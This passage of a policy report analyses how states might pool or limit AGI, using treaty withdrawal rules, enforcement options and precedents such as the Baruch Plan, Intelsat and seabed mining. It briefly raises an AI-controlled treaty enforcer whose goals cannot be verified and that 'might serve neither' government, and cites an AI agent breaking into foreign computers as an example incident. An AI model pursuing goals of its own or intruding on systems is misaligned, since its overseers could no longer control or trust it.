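A member that wanted its own AGI could also leave openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that they mainly regulate how a single state may leave. Notice periods range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval treaty also let members give notice only after about 14 years. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice and does not release a state that is fighting a war.

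The paper recommends a four-month withdrawal period for an agreement to limit AI. The main concern is that a country outside the agreement might start to catch up, and the fastest large AI data centre took about four months to build. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, the paper would favour having no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty without a withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies it, or all the parties consent.

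Legal rules may not stop a member from bypassing a common body. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it now has nuclear weapons, even though many other members don't recognise its withdrawal.

For a common AGI project, what a departing member could take with it may matter more than how much notice it gives. A member would keep its entire national project if the states had pooled only the proceeds, but if they had pooled the technology, it might have to leave behind the weights and every data centre outside its territory. With logarithmic utility, a state with a 95% chance of winning would abandon an even split if it could take everything with it, but would stay if leaving the technology behind cut its chance to 90%.

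This works only if the other members can enforce it. A departing host would still have the data centres on its soil, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. The treaty could require the host to shut those data centres down as soon as it gave notice that it was leaving, and let the other founders use the switch if it refused.

### What happens after someone cheats?

Detecting a violation does not stop it, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the other states should respond. Forethought has suggested several ways to make punishment more reliable.

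*Balanced growth*

An agreement that both powers will grow at the same rate works only if each quickly notices when the other pulls ahead. Suppose both agree to double their resources every year, but one secretly doubles its own every six months. It will have twice as much as its rival after one year and four times as much after two. If a fourfold lead is decisive, the rival has less than two years to notice and respond. If everything grew ten times faster, it would have about ten weeks.

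*Staged renegotiation*

The states could at first agree only on the resources they are likely to use within, say, 20 years, and negotiate about the rest later. But this does nothing to enforce the current agreement, and like any treaty that expires, it might lead the states to race to be stronger when they next negotiate.

*AI systems that enforce the terms*

Each state could give an AI system the authority to retaliate against violations, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" was a crude version, designed to launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI system could instead match the punishment to the violation, responding to a small one with a small penalty. A state could also install a system that would damage its own economy if it broke the treaty. Its leaders could then credibly promise to share, because keeping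 everything for themselves would no longer be worthwhile when the time came to share it.

The other side would have to be sure that the system worked as described, and a government might show inspectors one system and secretly install another. The system could also make mistakes. Suppose a false alarm would leave a state with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, the state would still prefer an even split to racing if the chance of a false alarm was below 46%. With square-root utility, the limit is 29%. Cautious states could therefore accept a quite unreliable system if they believed they would otherwise have to race.

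*Gradual merging*

Countries could gradually combine their functions until they depended on each other. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy, competition rules and, for some of them, the currency, partly to make war between them less likely. But AGI could weaken this dependence. A country whose machines can do nearly all useful work would no longer need its partners' workers, although it might still need their minerals or chip factories.

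### When the enforcer becomes the prize

Forethought's most ambitious suggestion is an impartial military that the United States and China would build together. AI systems would control it and enforce the treaty against either country. The obvious objection is that a force strong enough to do this would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture.

An enforcer strong enough to cancel one power's military lead can give an equal lead to whoever controls it, and this is hard to avoid. Suppose the two powers are equally strong, and the enforcer must be able to help the victim if one of them secretly gains a lead of 20 units of military force. The enforcer then needs at least 20 units of its own, so a power that captured it would lead by at least 20.

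Forethought replies that the objection may be much weaker for an enforcer controlled by AI. People can take bribes or stay loyal to their home country, whereas the two powers would design the AI's motives together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can yet give an AI a particular goal by adjusting its weights, or say with certainty why it made a particular choice. So neither government could currently confirm that the enforcer was impartial, and both might worry that it would serve neither of them.

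Another answer is to divide the power to enforce. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If states held keys that the chips in each other's data centres needed to run, there would be no central army to capture. However, withholding a key only stops chips that need one. It would not help against a hidden data centre or weapons a state had already built.

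*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member, which makes it unusual for states to want one. How much this should worry a state depends on what it expects without the project. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and a treaty would give it 80% of the prize and the laggard 20%. Each fears that the other will capture the common body and leave it with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, the leader should refuse to sign if it thinks the chance of this is above 8%, and the laggard should refuse only if it thinks the chance is above 88%.

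## What happened when states were asked to pool technology before?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority should own the world's most dangerous atomic facilities. This was the first serious attempt to put a technology under common control, and it failed partly because of fear that one member would control the authority. Later schemes involved less frightening technology. In 1964 the United States, which led in satellite communications, let other countries buy into its system, which became Intelsat. In 1982 a treaty promised to share the minerals of the deep seabed, which nobody could yet mine.

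### The atomic bomb: who gives up what first?

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the American plan in March 1946. Its expert advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspections alone could not stop countries from secretly making bombs. The advisers wanted an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to own the uranium mines, refine the ore and run every plant with a military use (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). States could keep their own power stations, using fuel that experts wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon.

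The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. If the scheme collapsed and each country seized the plants on its soil, no country would be far ahead. Forethought's plan to put half of an AGI project's computing power outside the United States follows similar logic.

Reaching that balance would have taken years, and the United States would have stayed ahead in the meantime. According to the transition chapter of Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a breakdown along the way would still leave the country "in a favorable position". The committee left the order of the steps to later negotiation. It thought the order might decide whether other states accepted the plan, but would not affect whether the plan worked.

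Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, made it tougher. In his speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working, with severe punishments for violators. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with a plan that put disarmament before controls.

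| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening step | A survey of uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, once controls work | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| How violators face punishment | Swift international penalties, which no great power can veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

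Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought his government was asking too much of the Soviet Union. He compared the Soviets to a card player with only two cards, their secrets about their scientific progress and about their uranium. The United States, he said, wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

The AGI example shows why the order of the steps matters. Suppose two states with logarithmic utility agree to move in stages towards an even split, and the leader would have a 70% chance of winning a race. The leader starts in good faith. But if the laggard's first disclosure raises the leader's chance to 95%, the leader does better by leaving, just as it would under a treaty that allowed withdrawal. If the leader disarms first, it runs the same risk that the other state will leave.

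The states could avoid this by taking turns and keeping each disclosure small, so that neither side's chance of winning ever rises above 92%. With square-root utility they would have almost no room for this, because a leader with a 70% chance is already close to refusing an even split, and the laggard's first small disclosure could end the deal.

*The veto and the reasons behind it*

In public, the two sides argued most about the veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could block its decisions, and Baruch insisted that none should be able to use the veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic treaty. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto made little practical difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval.

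Stalin had stronger reasons to refuse. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and he thought he could catch up. Without a deal, he could therefore expect a few years of American monopoly, followed by a world with two nuclear powers. To get a deal, he would have had to admit foreign inspectors, who might have shown American bombers where to strike, and trust an authority that one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers expected to be American in practice.

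The Soviet position changed, at least formally. In November 1946 Stalin let his foreign minister, Molotov, propose permanent international inspections, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1948, a draft directive for Soviet delegates still described quotas for atomic production as useless until states had banned the bomb.

American officials also had doubts. They had sent most of their troops home and wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many also expected to stay ahead for a long time. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Acheson–Lilienthal report predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. In 1944, two government science advisers had estimated the lead at only three or four years, according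 to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

So the United States overestimated its lead, and the Soviet Union could not easily correct the mistake. Proving its progress would have exposed its atomic programme, and perhaps the spies helping it, to the only country that could attack it with atomic bombs.

Powell's work on shifting power suggests that a leading state may strike before its rival catches up. Several American generals argued for a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, though a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to a war-weary public, poor intelligence about Soviet sites and a shortage of bombs (the United States had only 13 at the end of 1947). Overconfidence may also have helped keep the peace, because officials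 who thought the Soviet Union would take many years to catch up felt less pressure to attack.

The UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and a history by OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy, describes it as a dead letter by early 1947.

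The United States never had to give up any of its bombs, so nobody learned whether it would have given up all of them. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. They suggest that it might have had a chance if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, because a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find.

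### The deep seabed: a promise about the distant future

Lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the "common heritage of mankind", and in 1982 the Convention on the Law of the Sea set out a detailed system for mining it. An International Seabed Authority would license mining companies, and an international company, the Enterprise, would do some of the mining.

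Under the convention, an applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose which half to reserve for the Enterprise or developing countries. Since the applicant did not know which half it would lose, it had a good reason to divide the area fairly.

Without a treaty, the minerals would have gone to whoever could reach them. Only a few industrial countries had companies with a realistic chance of doing so, so developing countries had little to lose by signing. The industrial countries were giving up more, but nobody knew whether mining would ever be profitable, which made the promise easier to make. Suppose a risk-neutral state promises away half of a prize worth 10,000 units. If it thinks the prize has a 5% chance of materialising, it gives up 250 units on average, compared with 5,000 if the prize is certain.

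President Reagan still refused to sign in 1982, objecting among other things that private miners would have to transfer technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries. The convention also limited production and let three quarters of the member states eventually change the mining rules for all of them. The United States had an alternative, because a 1980 law let American companies apply for national licences to mine in international waters.

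Other industrial countries also held back, and after nearly four years of consultations the UN adopted the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, which overrides the original mining rules wherever the two conflict. The agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology and the majority's power to rewrite the system. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined.

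Many industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention, which developing countries had weakened largely to satisfy the United States. They might have done better to make some of the concessions conditional on American membership, although the changes also brought in other countries whose money and technology the Authority needed.

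*Mining without the treaty*

For three decades the American absence made little practical difference, because nobody was ready to mine. In April 2025 the Trump administration ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), in *Executive Order 14285* (2025), to speed up licences for international waters under the 1980 law. The order presented seabed minerals as a national security matter and aimed to counter China's growing influence over them.

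The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon applied through a new American subsidiary. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company expanded its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already hold exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority for parts of that area. The company can therefore keep a claim under the common system while it looks for better terms outside it.

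Others have followed. Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that, in the part of the Pacific that interests miners most, the areas companies have requested or received from the United States are about half as large as those the Authority has allocated in 25 years. Some of these areas overlap with ones the Authority is reserving to benefit developing countries.

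By early December 2026, nobody had begun commercial mining. NOAA had certified one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, meaning that it considered the company qualified and its plans sufficient. Conservation groups sued over the certification, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company's larger application also covers commercial mining, and Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by mid-December. That decision is only about certification, and PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that an environmental review would still have to follow.

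The Seabed Authority is moving more slowly. In July 2026, its council delayed its rules for commercial mining, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. Forty-six countries want to slow or pause the industry, mainly because of possible environmental damage and the lack of international rules.

The American government says that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute the legal basis for this. Because the United States never joined the convention, its conduct is mainly evidence about whether states will join such agreements. It had a good alternative to joining, and used it when the resource began to look valuable.

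No company has yet asked the Authority for permission to mine commercially, so the convention's 172 parties have not faced the main test of their promises. If American companies start making money first, members that have waited for the Authority's rules will have a stronger reason to copy the American approach. The executive order also called for a study of whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible. If the United States adopted one, other countries might receive a share on terms set by the United States.

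### Intelsat: a leader that needed partners

In the early 1960s, the United States was far ahead of its allies in communications satellites and had the rockets to launch them. Congress created a private company, Comsat, to develop the business, and in 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries agreed to own a global satellite system together. They based the first ownership shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic and allocated votes according to those shares.

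| Date | American position |
|---|---|
| 1964 | 61% of the votes, against 30.5% for Western Europe and 8.5% for Canada, Japan and Australia together |
| 1964–1973 | The share falls as countries join, but cannot drop below 50.6% |
| From 1973 | Ownership follows use of the system, and no member of the board can cast more than 40% of the votes |
| Mid-1980s | About a quarter of the ownership |
| 2000 | About a fifth |

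Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6% because later members could receive at most 17% in total, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion (61 × 0.83 = 50.6). Even at 61%, Comsat needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes to take major decisions, but the other members could do nothing without Comsat.

Everyone knew the Americans were ahead. If the Europeans had refused to join, they would have gone on using undersea cables and probably bought time on American satellites as ordinary customers. As part owners, they got a share of the revenue, some influence and a chance to win contracts. The 1964 terms were also temporary, so the countries that were behind could ask for more once they had gained experience.

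The United States could have started alone, but to connect New York with Paris by satellite, Comsat needed a ground station in France and the cooperation of the French telephone service. If, for example, an American system would have been worth 3,000 units and a shared one 10,000, a 61% share of the shared system would have been worth 6,100, about twice as much as the American one. If new members then tripled the shared system's value to 30,000 units, even a 25% share would be worth 7,500. A leading state can therefore gain while its share shrinks, when each new partner makes the whole system more valuable.

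The Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat was a bargain between a leader and its allies and customers, so it is better evidence about whether Britain or Japan would join an American AGI project than about whether China would.

*After the satellites worked*

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into service in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered most of the world. The United States then had a working technology and a majority of the votes. It might have refused to give anything up, but it negotiated permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 and ended its guaranteed majority. It also could no longer block a decision alone, because all but three of the board's members, voting together, could pass one regardless of how many shares they held.

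The United States also had power beyond its votes. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellites, they needed an American rocket. The United States agreed to provide one only if they did not use the satellites commercially, because commercial use would have competed with Intelsat. Europe responded by developing its own rocket, Ariane. If a member of an AGI project depended on a partner for chips, that partner could impose similar conditions, whatever the member's share of the votes.

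The United States also had little to gain by cheating. Comsat's first sale of shares, in 1964, raised $200 million, about 0.03% of America's annual output. Even complete control of the business would not have let the United States dominate its partners, and a quarrel would have damaged alliances that mattered far more.

Common ownership of Intelsat ended once states no longer needed it. In 1984 the Reagan administration decided to allow private American competitors, and from 1988 fibre-optic cables carried a growing share of transatlantic calls. In 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. The members transferred the satellites to a private company in 2001 in return for shares. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to make sure the company kept serving poor and remote countries. States had kept their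 promise to share for decades after the technology worked, but by the end they had little to gain by breaking it.

### How far do these cases apply to AGI?

Other states can see a satellite launch or a mining ship. An atomic bomb was harder to detect, but building one took uranium and large factories, and the first test revealed it. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to verify. In 2021, they also considered AI more public and international than early atomic technology, but companies have since become more secretive about how they build their best models. Governments negotiating over AGI might therefore understand a rival's general approach without knowing how close it is to success, a problem much like the one American officials had in 1946.

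AGI could also leave less time to negotiate. More than six months passed between Baruch's speech and the commission's vote, Intelsat took more than eight years to replace its temporary terms, and the seabed negotiations took 24 years to get from a declaration to rules that most industrial countries would accept. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, long enough for the Baruch negotiations but not for the other two. If AI greatly speeds up technological progress, even six months could be too long.

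Hiroshima had shown everyone what was at stake. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the bombing, together with a terrible war, made people willing to consider schemes that would normally have seemed naive. AGI may provide no comparable warning before somebody has won the race to build it.

Private ownership would also make AGI harder to pool. The American government could offer its atomic plants to the UN because it owned them, but companies are developing most of today's leading AI. A government that wanted to pool AGI would have to buy them out, take them over or persuade their shareholders. Comsat, the private company that held the American share of Intelsat, is a hopeful precedent because its investors profited when other countries joined. The Metals Company, however, found a government willing to let it bypass the common system. An AI developer with enormous data centres could not move as easily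 as a mining company can set up a subsidiary, but it could lobby its own government to stay out of any agreement.

The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AGI may be how final a victory would be. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), which looks to the Baruch Plan for lessons about superintelligence, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. States did adopt partial measures for nuclear technology, including the IAEA in 1957. These could be useful despite their gaps, because a few extra bombs did not let one country rule the others. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

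This changes both the incentive to agree to pool and the incentive to break the agreement later. Suppose the loser of a race can catch up, so that the winner ends up with 6,000 units and the loser with 4,000. Leaving aside the danger of war, two states with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning would each value the race as much as a guaranteed 4,900 units, so pooling would create a surplus of only about 200. If the loser is left with 1 unit, as in the AGI example, the surplus is 9,800. But the winner would also gain 5,000 units by breaking an even split, up from 1,000. The Soviet refusal in 1946 is therefore weak evidence that a laggard would refuse to share AGI, and American good faith in Intelsat is weak evidence that a winner would honor an agreement to share it.

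## Which states would sign today, and on what terms?

Intelsat worked partly because the United States could not connect New York with Paris without French help. In an AGI treaty, too, the terms a state could get would depend on what the others would lose if it stayed out. The United States currently leads the race, and China is its main rival. A few countries supply essential chips and machines, notably Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML. Most other countries have almost no chance of building AGI first.

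### Cheap laggards and expensive suppliers

Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning, the rival 29% and a laggard 1%, and all three have logarithmic utility. To sign, the leader would need at least 631 of the 10,000 units, the rival 14, and the laggard 1.1, which is barely more than the 1 unit it would keep after losing.

The laggard may still not get an offer. Suppose the leader and the rival have agreed to pool AGI and divide it equally, and the laggard has a 1% chance of beating their joint project. If they have linear utility, bringing the laggard in is worth about 50 units to each of them. If its chance is only 0.1%, which seems more realistic against two superpowers working together, bringing it in is worth about 5. With logarithmic utility, the figures are about 410 and 40. But every new member is another government that might leak the project's secrets or delay its decisions,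 so the leader might prefer to leave the laggard out.

The laggard could also refuse 1.1 units because it expects charity. If a mildly altruistic winner would give it 99 units anyway, the laggard would want about 104 units to sign.

A supplier can ask for much more, even if it has no chance of building AGI itself. Suppose a country makes a machine the leader needs, and refusing to sell it would cut the leader's chance of winning from 70% to 50%. A leader with linear utility would promise the supplier up to about 2,857 units of the prize to keep buying the machine. A leader with logarithmic utility would promise up to about 9,280, because it is more afraid of losing.

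The supplier has this power only until the race ends, and loses some of it whenever the leader stockpiles chips or builds its own factories. Since the winner might give it nothing afterwards, a sensible supplier would ask for something now, such as a security guarantee or data centres on its own soil. China is a supplier as well as a rival. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended until late November 2026 its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

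### Why treaties with many members tend to achieve little

A treaty that makes the race safer benefits every country, whether or not it signs, so each has a reason to let the others accept the limits. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyses the same problem in environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. In one of its models, countries decide whether to join and how much to contribute. In the other, they deal with each other repeatedly but can't rely on punishments that they would later agree to drop. In both, when many countries share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than they would without one.

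Suppose 100 countries can each work on making AI safer, and every unit of effort benefits every country by 1. A country that puts in e units of effort bears a cost of e² ÷ 2.

- **No treaty:** each country counts only its own benefit and makes 1 unit of effort. The total is 100, and each country gains 99.5 after costs.
- **Everyone joins:** each country counts the benefit to all 100 and makes 100 units of effort. The total is 10,000, and each gains 5,000.
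- **One country leaves:** the other 99 now make 99 units each, and the country that left makes 1. It loses 198 in benefits but saves almost 5,000 in costs, so it gains about 9,800.

Countries would keep leaving until only three were left. Each of the three would make 3 units of effort, raising the world total from 100 to just 106. If one left, the other two would cut their effort from 3 units to 2, and the country that left would lose as much in benefits as it saved in costs. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this as a carrot-and-stick mechanism, in which the remaining members punish themselves as well as the country that leaves. The punishment is enough to keep three countries together but is much too weak to do so for 100.

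A large treaty can last if it requires very little of its members. If 100 countries each had to make 1 unit of effort plus only 0.02 for each partner, all of them would stay in, but each would make about 3 units, compared with 100 under full cooperation. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2021) likewise found that many countries may join when members cooperate only partially.

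Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that environmental treaties have 25 members on average, more than the theory predicts. The first stage of the Kyoto Protocol bound 35 countries, but only to cut their emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels. Harstad suggests that gaps in the treaties may encourage countries to join. Climate treaties usually limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in green technology. If a country stays out, the members sign only a short-term agreement and wait for it to join the next one. Meanwhile they invest less, because a country with plenty of green technology will have to cut its emissions more under the next agreement. The extra pollution also harms the country that stayed out, which gives it a reason to join. This would help much less with AGI, because there may be no next agreement once somebody has won the race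 to build it.

States can also punish outsiders directly. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that had not joined, according to *Earth stewardship*. Members of an AGI treaty couldn't stop outsiders from benefiting from a safer race, but they could similarly threaten to refuse them chips, access to AGI and a share of the proceeds. Pooling the proceeds could therefore make a safety treaty easier to sustain, provided members were actually willing to give outsiders no share.

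### Sharing technology to keep laggards out

A leader could also pay a laggard to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a deal in which the payment is technology. Two states race towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, as AGI would. The race works like this:

1. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. The research may lead to a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
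2. Any discovery might turn out to be the breakthrough, which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser bears a cost.
3. Lesser discoveries are useful too. A state that has one to itself gets its full value in every period, but if both have it, each gets half.
4. At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can hand over some of what it knows.

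Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both stop cooperating for good.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and each state that does research causes accidents that cost both sides an average of 0.25. If both race, each incurs costs of 1.5 per period. The deal cuts this to 0.25 for the laggard and 1.25 for the leader. In return, the leader loses 0.45 per period for each discovery it shares. It accepts this because the deal also guarantees that it will reach the breakthrough first.

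The deal works in this example only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning to prefer the race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader is so likely to win that it won't give anything up for a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". The effect appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. When they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts a deal or drops out without getting anything in return.

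Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the leader would refuse to share at any distance, because it would have less to fear from a race.

*Why not pay in cash?*

If the leader paid the laggard money instead, the laggard would learn nothing and would fall further behind with every discovery. Eventually it could no longer threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal can unravel from the start. If the leader made a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

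Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the lagging state close enough to retaliate. Stafford and Trager found that sharing works best when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. In some other cases, only a cash deal works.

The leader doesn't always need inspections. Even if the laggard could do research in secret, it would prefer to comply when the breakthrough was distant or accidents were likely enough. If the laggard couldn't see what the leader had discovered, the leader could hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. But a leader that had made no discoveries for a while might have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard could mistake its bad luck for cheating.

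*The nuclear precedent*

Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries. Countries without the bomb objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. The superpowers had a reason to listen, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. The final version of 1968 also promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

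It isn't certain that the promise of technology persuaded countries to sign the treaty. Many also had an ally's nuclear protection. The historian Swango denies that the treaty was such a bargain, because the United States had not committed to helping countries that signed and was willing to help some that didn't. Some studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue the bomb.

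The model also concerns restraint before AGI, and in it the leader keeps the breakthrough for itself. A laggard that took the deal would have useful technology for a while and then certainly lose the race. If AGI quickly made that technology obsolete, the laggard would have given up its chance of winning for very little. Countries that renounced the bomb gave up less, because the nuclear powers could not dominate everyone else the way the winner of an AGI race could.

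### Paying for restraint with access or money

Instead of handing over discoveries, the leader could offer some of the benefits of AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes three ways to do this, and they differ in how well they would work as payment for restraint:

- **Resources**, such as chips, data and training methods, are worth most to a state that wants its own AI industry. But they would also help it race if it broke the deal.
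- **Access** to finished AI systems gives away much less. If the leader runs the systems on its own computers, it can cut off a state that breaks the rules, but it can also cut off one that keeps them.
- **Money** doesn't directly reveal any technology, though the leader may stop paying once the other state can no longer catch up.

The paper suggests making access conditional on following safety rules. This could also appeal to the leading state because its companies would gain customers abroad.

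Benefit sharing may be redundant, however, if the market spreads AI anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries. Suppose the leader offers a laggard AI services worth 100 units, but the laggard could get 80 units of value by buying similar services from a company. The leader's offer then adds only 20 units, which the laggard should compare with whatever the treaty asks it to give up. To make its offer more attractive, the leader would have to share systems that its companies don't sell, which would be riskier.

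### Could the middle powers pool their own efforts?

Countries outside the United States and China could also pool AI without waiting for either. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier AI together. These are countries with researchers, data and computers, but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone.

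The main argument for training a model jointly is that the cost of training, unlike the cost of running the model, doesn't rise with the number of users. Several countries can therefore train one model for about what one country would pay alone. Abecassis and colleagues expected the most expensive training run to cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading computing cluster to cost more than $20 billion. They estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

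They argue that these countries must choose between dependency and weakness if they lack their own frontier AI. If they buy American or Chinese systems, the supplier can withhold its best models, copy their data or threaten to cut them off. If they avoid foreign systems, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Free models that anyone can download don't solve this, because governments may stop companies from releasing them once they become dangerous enough.

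Suppose ten countries each have a 0.5% chance of winning the race to AGI alone, and would divide the prize equally if they won together. Joining a shared project would increase each country's expected share of the prize if the project had more than a 5% chance of winning.

| Joint chance of winning | Value to each with linear utility | Value to each with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| No joint project | about 51 units | about 1.05 units |
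| 5% | about 51 units | about 1.4 units |
| 10% | about 101 units | about 2 units |

If the joint project's chance of success is only the sum of its members' separate chances, it helps only the cautious countries, but if cooperation doubles that total, every member gains. The leader would also gain more from partnering with them, because doing so would remove a larger threat.

Under the blueprint, a few central laboratories and computing sites in several countries would share the work. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and under some agreements they might receive benefits according to what they put in. The founders would decide whether to license the models, release them openly or run them centrally.

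Talent may be harder to pool than the blueprint suggests. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who grew up in countries such as France or India and now work for American companies, and a joint project would have to persuade them to leave. The project would also need advanced chips, which mostly come from American companies, so the United States could slow it down by refusing to sell them. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be in a stronger position, because it could respond by withholding machines and parts used to make the chips.

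Researchers and policy experts wrote the blueprint, not governments. Official European plans are about building computing power. The blueprint counted on five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. These could supply some of a joint project's computers, but building them doesn't commit any country to owning AGI in common.

### What the United States and China have agreed

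In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The American statement refers to "Super Intelligence", but this is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

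Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the agreement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The two countries would likely use the channel if, for example, an AI agent from one broke into computers in the other.

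On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round of talks was due around the time of Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. It produced three public results:

- **Joint guardrails.** Trump announced that he and Xi would set some together. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. It was still a notable change, because he had argued that regulation would help China to win.
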